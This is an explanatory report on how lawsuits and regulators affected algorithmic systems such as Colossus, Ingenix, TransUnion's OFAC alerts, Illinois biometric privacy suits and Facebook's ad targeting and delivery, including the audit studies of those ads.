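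Many defendants settled, and Romano and Hunter say class members received over $400 million. Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million* gives a lower total that includes settlements still awaiting approval, so the two figures may come from different stages of the case. Defendants said they settled because of the cost of litigation, which included searching injury files going back to 1996. Jim Copland of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, called the case a typical "class-action shakedown". Legal Newsline reported that the judge still had more than 60 motions to decide. The insurers' explanation could be true even if the software did lead to underpayments.

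The suit asked for an end to the software, but insurers went on using it. The changes Romano and Hunter describe came mostly from regulatory pressure. In 2006, as states looked more closely at Colossus, CSC added steps to the tuning process. Romano, who attended a meeting about the new steps, says part of the discussion was about how they would make the system harder for regulators to understand.

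In August 2010 Allstate reached an agreement with 47 states, separately from the class action, and paid $10 million. It promised to tell claimants when it used Colossus, to change its tuning procedure, and to stop rewarding adjusters for settling above or below the recommended value. Romano and Hunter welcomed the disclosure but thought the new tuning rules made no real difference. The agreement also didn't require Allstate to give claimants the report showing which injuries the adjuster had entered, which would have let them check the entries against a doctor's notes. In 2012 CSC was still marketing Colossus.

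### Ingenix and the price of a doctor's visit

A similar dispute over health insurance ended with the system's closure, mainly because of a state attorney general. Many health plans promise to pay a percentage, often 80 percent, of the "usual and customary" charge for out-of-network doctors. Insurers looked up that charge in databases run by Ingenix, a subsidiary of the large insurer UnitedHealth. Insurers also supplied the data, and they paid less when the listed charge was low.

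Most of the cost of a low benchmark fell on patients. Suppose that a doctor charges $1,000, that this is the true customary rate, that the plan pays 80 percent, and that the patient owes the rest:

| Benchmark in the database | Insurer pays | Patient owes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (accurate) | $800 | $200 |
| $900 (10% too low) | $720 | $280 |
| $720 (28% too low) | $576 | $424 |

The last row follows an example on Legal Examiner, a law blog. Each 1 percent by which the benchmark is too low raises the patient's share by 4 percent, because the patient normally pays only a fifth of the bill but must cover the insurer's whole shortfall. When the benchmark is 28 percent too low, the patient's share more than doubles, yet the patient sees only that the doctor charged more than the insurer considers normal.

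New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found underpayments of 10 to 28 percent for medical services across the state, according to The Hospitalist. He announced an industry-wide investigation in February 2008. In January 2009 UnitedHealth agreed to close its two databases and pay $50 million toward a replacement run by a non-profit, according to MPR News' *UnitedHealth settlement could affect insurance costs nationwide* (2009). The non-profit would also build a website where patients could see what insurers would pay for common services, according to Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealth Group to Pay $50M to Settle NY Reimbursement Probe*. Other insurers followed because Cuomo pursued them too. Two in upstate New York agreed to stop using Ingenix, reprocess old claims, repay customers, and contribute $775,000 and $300,000 to the new database, according to ThinkAdvisor's *2 N.Y. Health Insurers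 Agree to Stop Using Database* (2009).

The American Medical Association (AMA) and two state medical associations had been suing UnitedHealth over the same database since 2000. Days after the deal with Cuomo, UnitedHealth settled that class action for $350 million, which the AMA called the largest monetary settlement of a class action against a single US health insurer. The settlement covered out-of-network services going back to 1994, and UnitedHealth admitted no wrongdoing, KFF Health News reported. UnitedHealth said its agreement with the attorney general would make information about doctors' fees more transparent.

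The private suit produced seven times as much money as UnitedHealth's deal with Attorney General Cuomo, but Cuomo got the databases closed. He did so within a year of announcing his investigation, when the private plaintiffs had been in court for more than eight years. Their suit may have helped him by drawing attention to the problem, and his findings probably helped them settle. If he had not acted, UnitedHealth would most likely have paid the plaintiffs and kept the Ingenix databases running.

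The non-profit opened in 2009 as FAIR Health. It still publishes benchmarks and runs a free website for patients, which makes it the most durable reform in these early cases. The reform lasted because a separate organization owned the benchmarks, so UnitedHealth could not quietly restore the old ones. But insurers could stop using the benchmarks by writing a different payment rule into their plans. The New York Times reported in 2012 that many were switching to rules based on Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, whose fees are usually much lower than what doctors charge.

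Large insurers, including UnitedHealth's, have also used MultiPlan, a company that recommends payments for out-of-network claims. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, MultiPlan and insurers often collect higher fees from employers when doctors are paid less. Where the law lets doctors bill patients for the rest of the charge, patients can owe more, as they could under Ingenix. Doctors and hospitals have since sued MultiPlan and several insurers under antitrust law, alleging that the insurers use its recommendations to jointly hold down payments. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the main claims. MultiPlan, now called Claritev, denies wrongdoing and says that it controls costs for employers and patients.

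### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, began selling lenders a check of customers' names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list, and companies that deal with anyone on it face heavy penalties. TransUnion sent each customer's name to a vendor, Accuity, whose software compared it with the list. If the name was similar to one on the list, an alert appeared on the customer's credit report.

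Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944, went to buy a car in Colorado in 2005. Her credit score was about 760, but the dealer's copy of her report said that her name matched the list, which included a "Cortes Quintero, Sandra". Staff kept her waiting for hours and talked of calling the FBI. She contacted TransUnion four times. It told her that her report contained no such alert, which was true of the version it sent to consumers but not of the one it sold to businesses. A landlord's copy still carried the alert in June 2006, according to *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the decision of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that describes these events.

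TransUnion's lawyers had decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, didn't cover the alerts, partly because the vendor stored the data. TransUnion also said that the only detail given for every entry on the list was a name. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The Third Circuit upheld the result in August 2010 and said that TransUnion could have compared birth dates where the list gave them. By the time of the trial, TransUnion had protected Cortez by blocking alerts for anyone named Sandra Cortez.

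The appeals ruling in the next case, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020) to its Supreme Court petition, describes what changed for other consumers. In November 2010 TransUnion changed the wording of the alert from "match" to "potential match". It also began to require identical names, and the false-positive rate fell from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If that rate is the share of checks that wrongly produced an alert, a million checks would have led to 5,000 false alerts instead of 50,000. This is the clearest measured improvement in any of these early cases, and it followed one woman's lawsuit. But the Treasury had also written to TransUnion in October 2010 about harm to innocent consumers, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuit alone.

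TransUnion asked Accuity for better software, which arrived in 2013, but did not add a second check, such as a birth date. It couldn't show that any alert it had ever sold was correct. The court later estimated that $8 million was about half a percent of TransUnion's net worth. By that estimate, Cortez's $150,000 would be about 0.01 percent.

In February 2011 a Nissan dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because he was on "a terrorist list". Ramirez was born in 1976, but one of the two men whose names supposedly matched his was born in 1951. TransUnion had begun telling flagged consumers about the alerts, but it sent the warning separately from the credit report, with no instructions for disputing it. Ramirez's wife bought the car, and he canceled a family vacation abroad.

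He sued in 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received the same letter between January and July 2011. *9th Circuit cuts jury award against TransUnion* (2020), from the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, reports that TransUnion made two arguments. It said that it hadn't broken the law willfully, because it had reformed after the earlier suit, and that 80 percent of the class hadn't claimed damages. The jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cut the punitive damages, leaving a total of about $40 million. It said that willfulness might have been a difficult question before the *Cortez* ruling, but wasn't afterwards. *Cortez*, though decided in another region, had put TransUnion on notice, but it hadn't forced the company to fix the problem fully.

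The U.S. Supreme Court then reduced the class in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Court held, 5 to 4, that a violation of a statute isn't enough by itself. The injury must be concrete, meaning real, and intangible harms count mainly when they resemble ones that courts have traditionally recognized. Every class member needs such an injury to recover damages.

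TransUnion had sent businesses the credit reports of 1,853 class members during the seven months. The majority held that those people could sue because labeling someone a potential terrorist to a lender resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert on file but could not sue over it, because the majority compared it to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters. If each of the 1,853 had kept the Ninth Circuit's reduced award, TransUnion would have owed about $9 million instead of $40 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in August 2021.

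Justice Thomas, joined by three other justices, dissented on the ground that violating a person's private legal rights had historically been enough to bring a suit, according to the Federalist Society's summary. The majority wrote that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, and that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public. On this view, Congress can't give private individuals the job of enforcing a law simply by attaching a fixed sum to every violation.

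Some suits are still possible after the ruling. It binds only federal courts, so state courts can set their own rules on standing. People who face a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can still ask a federal court for an order to prevent it, but lawyers usually take cases for the damages, and an order alone brings none. The ruling also gives companies a reason to catch bad records before sending them out, which is sensible, but it makes suits over errors still in a database much less likely.

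It has already affected a similar case. A housing applicant sued another company over how it handled possible matches to the same Treasury list. According to *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states held that he had to show that someone had read and understood the misleading alert, whether or not he lost the home because of it. A company's records may show that it sent a report but not what the landlord read, and evidence of what each landlord read would be very hard to collect for a class of thousands.

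## Face recognition and fixed damages, 2015 to 2026

An Illinois law allows the kind of suit that the Supreme Court restricted in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. If a company scans someone's face or fingerprint without permission, that person can sue in state court for a fixed sum without showing any other harm. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) reports that by 2022 this law had led to technology companies' largest settlements over face recognition. If fixed damages change what companies build, the effect should be easiest to see in Illinois.

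### How the damages add up

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008. Under the Act, before a company collects biometric data, it must tell people what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Its 2017 text excludes photographs, but plaintiffs have sued over the measurements that software takes from photographs.

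The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, the section on lawsuits, sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is larger. A company that loses also pays the plaintiff's legal fees, and a judge can order it to stop the violation. The section does not require a system to be accurate or to treat groups equally. An employer with a fingerprint clock can often comply by adding a consent form, without changing the clock.

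Hardly anyone used the law until 2015, when lawyers filed five test cases, four of them against Facebook, according to an insurance broker's blog post (Hirsch, *Use of Biometric Information as a business tool*). The big increase came after January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a mother could sue the amusement-park company Six Flags without showing any injury beyond a violation of the law. She said the company had taken her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass without proper consent. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 suits under the Act in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020.

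Most BIPA suits have little to do with face recognition. *Who Benefits from BIPA* (2023), a study by the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88% were disputes between workers and employers over biometric time clocks. Workers use these clocks several times a day, so counting each scan separately greatly increases the possible damages. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a new claim arises with every scan. TechREG Chronicle (2024) put the possible damages against one fast-food company at $17 billion.

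The possible total damages are the number of people times the number of violations per person times the fixed sum, which is $5,000 per violation in the table. The first row comes from a suit against the Union Pacific railroad, the second from Greenberg Traurig's *BIPA Update Illinois Limits Liability and Clarifies Electronic Consent*, and the third is invented.

| Who sues | Every scan counts | One recovery per person |
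|---|---|---|
| One railroad worker with about 1,500 scans | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| 1,000 employees with 500 scans each | $2.5 billion | $5 million |
| 1 million users of an app with 4 scans each | $20 billion | $5 billion |

In August 2024 Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to limit how often a person can recover damages. A person can now recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, and at most once for each outside recipient of the data. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the new limit to suits that were already pending. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) called the ruling a "watershed win" for defendants. State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of an Illinois statute, so they could still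 decide otherwise.

The amendment helps employers far more than it helps companies with millions of users. Apple faces a class action over face scans in the iPhone's Photos app that could be worth up to $32.5 billion, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). That total equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

Filings under the Act fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Duane Morris cited in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The smaller awards probably explain much of the drop, but some employers may have started collecting consent forms, which was the law's purpose. Either change would reduce filings, so the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

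### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook used to compare faces in uploaded photos with stored templates of its users' faces to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, saying it had never obtained the consent the Act requires. Facebook settled for $650 million, and a federal judge approved the deal in early 2021. The settlement also required Facebook to switch face recognition off by default for users who hadn't opted in, and to delete class members' templates unless they agreed to let the company keep them.

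In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, went much further: it shut down the tagging system and deleted more than a billion templates, most of which must have belonged to people outside Illinois. This suit preceded the largest product change of any suit under the Act.

It is harder to say how much of the change the suit caused. The company said it was looking for "the right balance" in its use of face recognition, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). Critics and regulators were also pressing it, as Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* notes. One of those regulators was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2019 it had made Facebook set up a privacy committee of independent directors, partly to limit Mark Zuckerberg's power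 to make privacy decisions alone, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025).

The suit was probably a large part of the reason for the shutdown. Deleting the templates everywhere removed the risk of another case like it, in Illinois or in any state that copied the law. But tag suggestions were probably not worth much to Facebook, so the shutdown is weak evidence of what a company would do if a suit threatened a product that made most of its money.

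Other companies paid smaller sums under the Act: Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million. TikTok also had to train its staff on privacy and have outsiders certify that the training worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, doubts that training alone changes a company's incentives or the design of its product.

Meta has partly reversed its shutdown. Since late 2024 it has used face matching against scam advertisements that show celebrities, comparing the faces in the ads with official profile photos. It has extended the system to the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to TechCity, a technology news site. This use is much narrower than tagging, and it mostly protects the people whose faces Meta scans.

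Meta's plans for its smart glasses are closer to the old system, and in some ways go further. In February 2026, people involved told reporters that Meta wanted to add a feature called "Name Tag" that would let wearers identify the people in view. In June, WIRED found code for it in the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that Meta had added the main components as early as January but hadn't switched the feature on.

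Meta removed its facial recognition code a day after WIRED's story and called the feature purely exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). The story got the code removed faster than a lawsuit would have. But Meta made no binding promise to leave the code out and can restore it in any update.

Consent would be harder to get for the glasses than for photo tagging. Facebook could have asked its own users for permission, but someone who walks past a person wearing the glasses may have no Meta account and no chance to refuse. If Meta launches the feature everywhere in the US except Illinois, that would be good evidence that the right to sue still affects its decisions.

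### Clearview's two settlements

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back pictures of that person from the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion.

The New York Times reported on Clearview AI in January 2020, and several lawsuits followed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in Illinois state court and settled in May 2022. Other plaintiffs brought class actions, which a court combined into one federal case in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit described the ACLU settlement and the class-action settlement in its July 2026 opinion, *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (FindLaw).

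The ACLU's settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois Act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage, and the class action named the department store Macy's as one of them. Clearview now sells only to federal and state agencies and their contractors. The court dates that change to the ACLU settlement "at the latest", so Clearview may have dropped some private customers while the suits were pending.

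Clearview still sells the same kind of face search to government agencies. The Illinois Act doesn't cover state and local agencies, so the settlement left Clearview with the customers least subject to the Act.

The opt-out has spread only where another law required it. According to the Seventh Circuit, Clearview extended it to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when they passed biometric privacy laws. The opt-out covers California and Virginia but not New York. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a study of privacy policies, found that Clearview's policy used the word "biometric" only in its section for Illinois. The general sections referred to "face vector data" instead and included no way for a reader in New York or Germany to opt out.

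The class action sought money, and Clearview had little. A retired judge who mediated the talks said the company couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The parties estimated Clearview's value at about $225 million, which 45,000 claims of $5,000 each would have used up. Beyond that point, larger fixed damages give a company no more reason to change, because it can't lose more than it has.

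The class's lawyers therefore agreed to a settlement based on a stake in the company. The class would get the value of a 23% stake, about $51.75 million at that estimate, if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the settlement, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and class members elsewhere in the country one. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

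Two class members objected with the help of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would earn more if Clearview grew. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on different grounds, because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. All eight original named plaintiffs had also refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

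The court did not object in principle to the stake or the lack of restrictions. It thought Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that the ACLU had already won most of what an Illinois court could order. A trial might have bankrupted the company before it paid anyone. The parties could therefore return with a similar deal, as long as someone separately represented the remaining class members.

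Whether that would be a good result depends on what the suit was for. Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers had suggested continuing until Clearview went bankrupt. This would have paid the class little or nothing, but it might have closed the service, unless a buyer had taken over the database. A lawyer whose fee comes from the settlement has a reason to prefer that the company survive. The ACLU gave up little by asking for limits on sales, and of the two settlements, only the ACLU's has changed what Clearview does.

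### Which came first at HireVue

HireVue sells software for video job interviews, and some of its models used to analyze candidates' faces. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, saying that visual analysis added little now that language analysis had improved. HireVue says that it began phasing out the facial analysis models in 2020 and had retired all of them by February 2023, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026).

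The plaintiffs probably filed the private suit in January 2022, since it covers interviews from January 27, 2017, and the Act gives people five years to sue. By then HireVue had been withdrawing the models for at least a year, so the suit can't have started the process, though it may have led the company to withdraw the last of them sooner.

The complaint to the FTC fits the timing better, but the threat of a lawsuit may also have played a part. Plaintiffs filed 173 federal suits under the Illinois Act in 2020, and a company that analyzed faces in job interviews had good reason to expect one. HireVue's own explanation could be true too. If the facial analysis barely improved the predictions, even a small legal risk would have made it not worth keeping.

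In June 2026 an Illinois judge gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement with HireVue, more than three years after the company had removed the last of the models. Class members who filed a claim could expect about $150 each, compared with the Act's minimum of $1,000 for a proven violation. Their lawyers could ask for up to a third of the fund. HireVue denies that it collected biometric data covered by the Act. The judge was due to consider final approval on October 28. The answer to the first of the six questions, whether the company only paid, appears to be yes, but only because HireVue had already made the change.

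### Did the law drive products out of Illinois?

Business groups say that the Act has deprived Illinois of useful technology. *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), a statement from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that companies have limited their offerings in Illinois or left the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Research Shows IL Privacy Lawsuits on the Rise* (2021) describes Illinois as "stuck in the analog past", without conveniences such as vending machines that take payment by fingerprint. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* reports that Illinois business groups asked for further changes to the Act in 2025, arguing that it deters AI development and investment in computing infrastructure.

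These groups represent companies that face the suits, so they have an interest in the answer, but some of what they say is probably right. Yew and Xiang, who don't argue for the industry, also write that the Act has given companies a reason to disable features that use face data in Illinois before anyone sues.

The Act doesn't ban any of these products. A company can offer them if it gets written consent, so the disagreement is about why some companies would rather leave. They may expect many customers to refuse when asked, in which case the law is protecting people who would have said no. Or they may fear making a small mistake in the consent form, which under the per-scan reading could have cost a mid-sized employer billions of dollars. The economist Anja Lambrecht says in Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience* that this risk made companies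 more cautious. The 2024 amendment should have reduced the fear of mistakes without affecting how many customers would refuse. If features return to Illinois over the next few years, that fear was probably what kept them away.

There is very little data on whether lawsuits under the Act changed companies' software. The two main studies of the Act count lawsuits and don't track products. Fensom and colleagues sorted 909 federal cases by industry and technology. The Chamber of Progress also looked at who received the money. In eight settlements over harm to consumers, the plaintiffs' law firms received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case, and individuals received $506 each. This comparison is less damning than it sounds because it sets one firm's fee for a whole case against one person's share of the settlement.

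Fensom and colleagues' cases suggest that companies were still launching face-scanning products in Illinois when the legal risk was well known. Suits over virtual try-on tools, which show shoppers how a product would look on their faces, have been increasing, and suits over software that watches students during online exams rose during the pandemic. People can generally bring such a suit only if they used the product in Illinois. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld the certification of a class of people who had used Amazon's try-on tool in Illinois since September 2016, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025).

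The Amazon case complicates both sides' arguments. Amazon kept the tool available in Illinois, so the Act didn't drive it out. If the plaintiffs are right, the Act didn't lead Amazon to get proper consent either, despite the enormous amounts at stake.

A better study would compare Illinois with Texas and Washington, which also had biometric data laws in 2022 but did not let individuals sue under them. Researchers could check which face-scanning features companies offered in each state before and after the Six Flags ruling of 2019. If features disappeared from Illinois but stayed in the other two states, the likely cause would be private suits rather than the consent rules.

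## Housing, job and credit ads on Facebook, 2016 to 2026

The suits over face scans left little evidence about products. Facebook's advertising system is easier to study because anyone can buy an ad and see roughly who received it. Researchers did this after each of the company's two main discrimination settlements, one with private plaintiffs in 2019 and one with the Justice Department in 2022.

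Federal law bans discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and others from seeing some of their ads. The first private suits followed that November.

### How an ad finds its audience

An advertiser starts by choosing a pool of people who could see the ad. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, advertisers used to do this mainly through drop-down menus, with options such as gender, age and religious affiliation. They could also include or exclude people by ZIP code, or by drawing a red line around an area on a map. If they uploaded a list of their customers, a tool called Lookalike Audiences would build a pool of similar users.

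Facebook then decides which people in the pool actually see the ad. Whenever it has a chance to show someone an ad, it runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

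The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook's software usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

In an invented example, an employer bids $2 a click on an ad for truck drivers, and the ad has a quality score of 0.01. Facebook predicts a 3% chance that Dan will click and a 1% chance that Ana will, perhaps because more men clicked on similar ads in the past. The ad's total score is the bid times the chance of a click, plus the quality score, which comes to 0.07 for Dan and 0.03 for Ana. If a shoe ad scores 0.05 for both, Dan sees the job and Ana sees the shoes, although the employer wanted to reach both. A settlement that changes only advertisers' targeting menus wouldn't change this result.

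### What the private plaintiffs won in 2019

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three local fair-housing groups sued Facebook in New York in March 2018. A year later Facebook settled their suit and four other legal actions brought by job seekers, consumers and a union. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement with Facebook, lists all five.

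The NFHA's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) gave the plaintiffs $1.95 million for damages, expenses and legal fees, plus $500,000 in advertising credit. The plaintiffs were organizations, so people who had missed an ad got nothing directly. Facebook also agreed to change its tools:

- Advertisers would have to say whether an ad was for housing, a job or credit, and Facebook would look for ads that they had failed to declare.
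- Advertisers could no longer choose people by age, gender or ZIP code for these ads, and any area they picked had to extend at least 15 miles from its center.
- The menus would drop options that described or seemed related to a protected group. The agreement's list of these groups went beyond race and sex to include immigration status, political affiliation and source of income.
- The Lookalike tool would stop using age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code. It could still use a person's profession, field of study and online behavior, such as the pages and apps they used.
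- Anyone would be able to search all current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people.

The NFHA agreement bound Facebook only on housing ads, but the joint statement applied most of the same rules to job and credit ads.

The plaintiffs got limited means of checking the results. They could create test ads but had to make sure no user saw them, so they could find out which menu options Facebook offered, but not who received an ad. Facebook had to report to the NFHA every six months, and either side could mark the reports confidential. It had to disclose which audience tools were available, "not how those audience selection tools are used". Facebook promised only to have researchers study possible bias in the auction and to consider reforms.

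In return, the plaintiffs gave up any claims over audience selection tools until the agreement ended, three years after the new system started. The agreement defines these tools as the ones advertisers use to choose an audience, so it probably left the plaintiffs free to sue over the auction.

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that getting this right was "deeply important to me and all of us at Facebook", according to Eidelson and Frier (2019), in *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord*. The settlements didn't cover the advertisers. The ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* notes that charges against more than 70 employers remained open, as did a proposed class action against hundreds of large employers.

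From December 2019, Facebook required US advertisers to declare housing, job and credit ads and to use the restricted menus for them. Some ads still got past the new rules. In May 2020 a Wisconsin health care agency ran a job ad that excluded people over 54 and targeted users with an "African American multicultural affinity", The Verge reported. Facebook's detection software presumably missed it. The agreement had acknowledged that the software would miss some of these ads and wrongly flag others.

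### Testing the new tool

Facebook called its restricted version of the Lookalike tool Special Ad Audiences. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the restricted tool built less skewed audiences than the original. They used public voter records, which give each person's gender and age, to make source lists with a known makeup.

For gender, they drew lists of 10,000 New York voters each, with the share of men ranging from 0% to 100%. The paper says there were seven lists but gives eight different shares, so there were probably eight. They gave each list to both tools, asked for an audience equal to 1% of the US population, and showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google Search.

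The ad based on the all-female list reached an audience that was 96.1% women through the old tool and 91.2% women through the new one. The share of men more than doubled, but an employer using the new tool would still have reached about ten women for every man. The all-male list reached over 99% men through the old tool and over 95% through the new one. The results for age were similar. Lists of 18-to-24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22, and lists of people over 65 produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63.

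Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated it using North Carolina voter records, which include race. They built audiences from 10,000 Black voters and 10,000 white voters. They then excluded much larger lists of Black and white voters, one list at a time, and measured how much Facebook's estimate of the audience's daily reach fell. In one example, excluding the white list cut the estimate from 397,000 to 360,000. Facebook could reach 81,000 people on that list, so about 46% of them (37,000) must have been in the audience.

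| Source list | Tool | Share of reachable Black voters in the audience | Share of reachable white voters in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The new tool looks slightly worse in this run. With the Black source list, a Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a white voter to be in the old tool's audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the new tool's. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old tool's. Both results leave out the many people in these audiences who weren't in the voter lists, so the evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender.

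The researchers also used Facebook as an example of an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they aimed a job ad at a Special Ad audience built from these users, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached through the Special Ad audience, compared with 15% through the random one.

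The tool could rebuild these patterns without using gender or age because the pages, apps and ads that people use are correlated with both. The settlement had explicitly allowed Facebook to keep using data on that behavior. Sapiezynski and colleagues said they did not think Facebook had broken the agreement or built the tool incorrectly, but the audiences barely changed.

In August 2019 the housing department proposed changing its disparate impact rules to protect companies whose models don't use protected traits or close substitutes for them. The results suggest this defense could protect a tool that still produces heavily skewed audiences.

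The researchers also tested the auction by showing several job ads to the same Special Ad audience, built from a roughly gender-balanced list of random users. They did not target any of the ads by gender, but the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. A Lookalike tool that produced unbiased audiences would not have removed this skew.

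### The Justice Department's settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, after the housing department had investigated and charged the company, and the parties settled the same day the suit was filed. The complaint challenged the old menus, the Lookalike tool and the auction's predictions. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The penalty was about 6% of what the NFHA plaintiffs had received in cash. By comparison, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims over young users (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*).

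The other terms went further than those of 2019. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also had to build a system to reduce the skew that the auction added, and agree with the Justice Department on numerical targets. The deal would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on the system by the end of 2022, Orrick notes, so Meta had a reason to make an acceptable offer. In January 2023 the department announced the targets and said that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

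Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is based on everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen audience and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all the ad views, or impressions, that these people received in that time. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. For gender, the formula is:

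Variance = ½ × (|eligible ratio for men − delivery ratio for men| + |eligible ratio for women − delivery ratio for women|)

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible impressions, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to remove the variance. The calculation for race works the same way with four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

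The targets set the share of housing ads that had to stay within a given variance, which the settlement calls coverage. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, gives the targets and results. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
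|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

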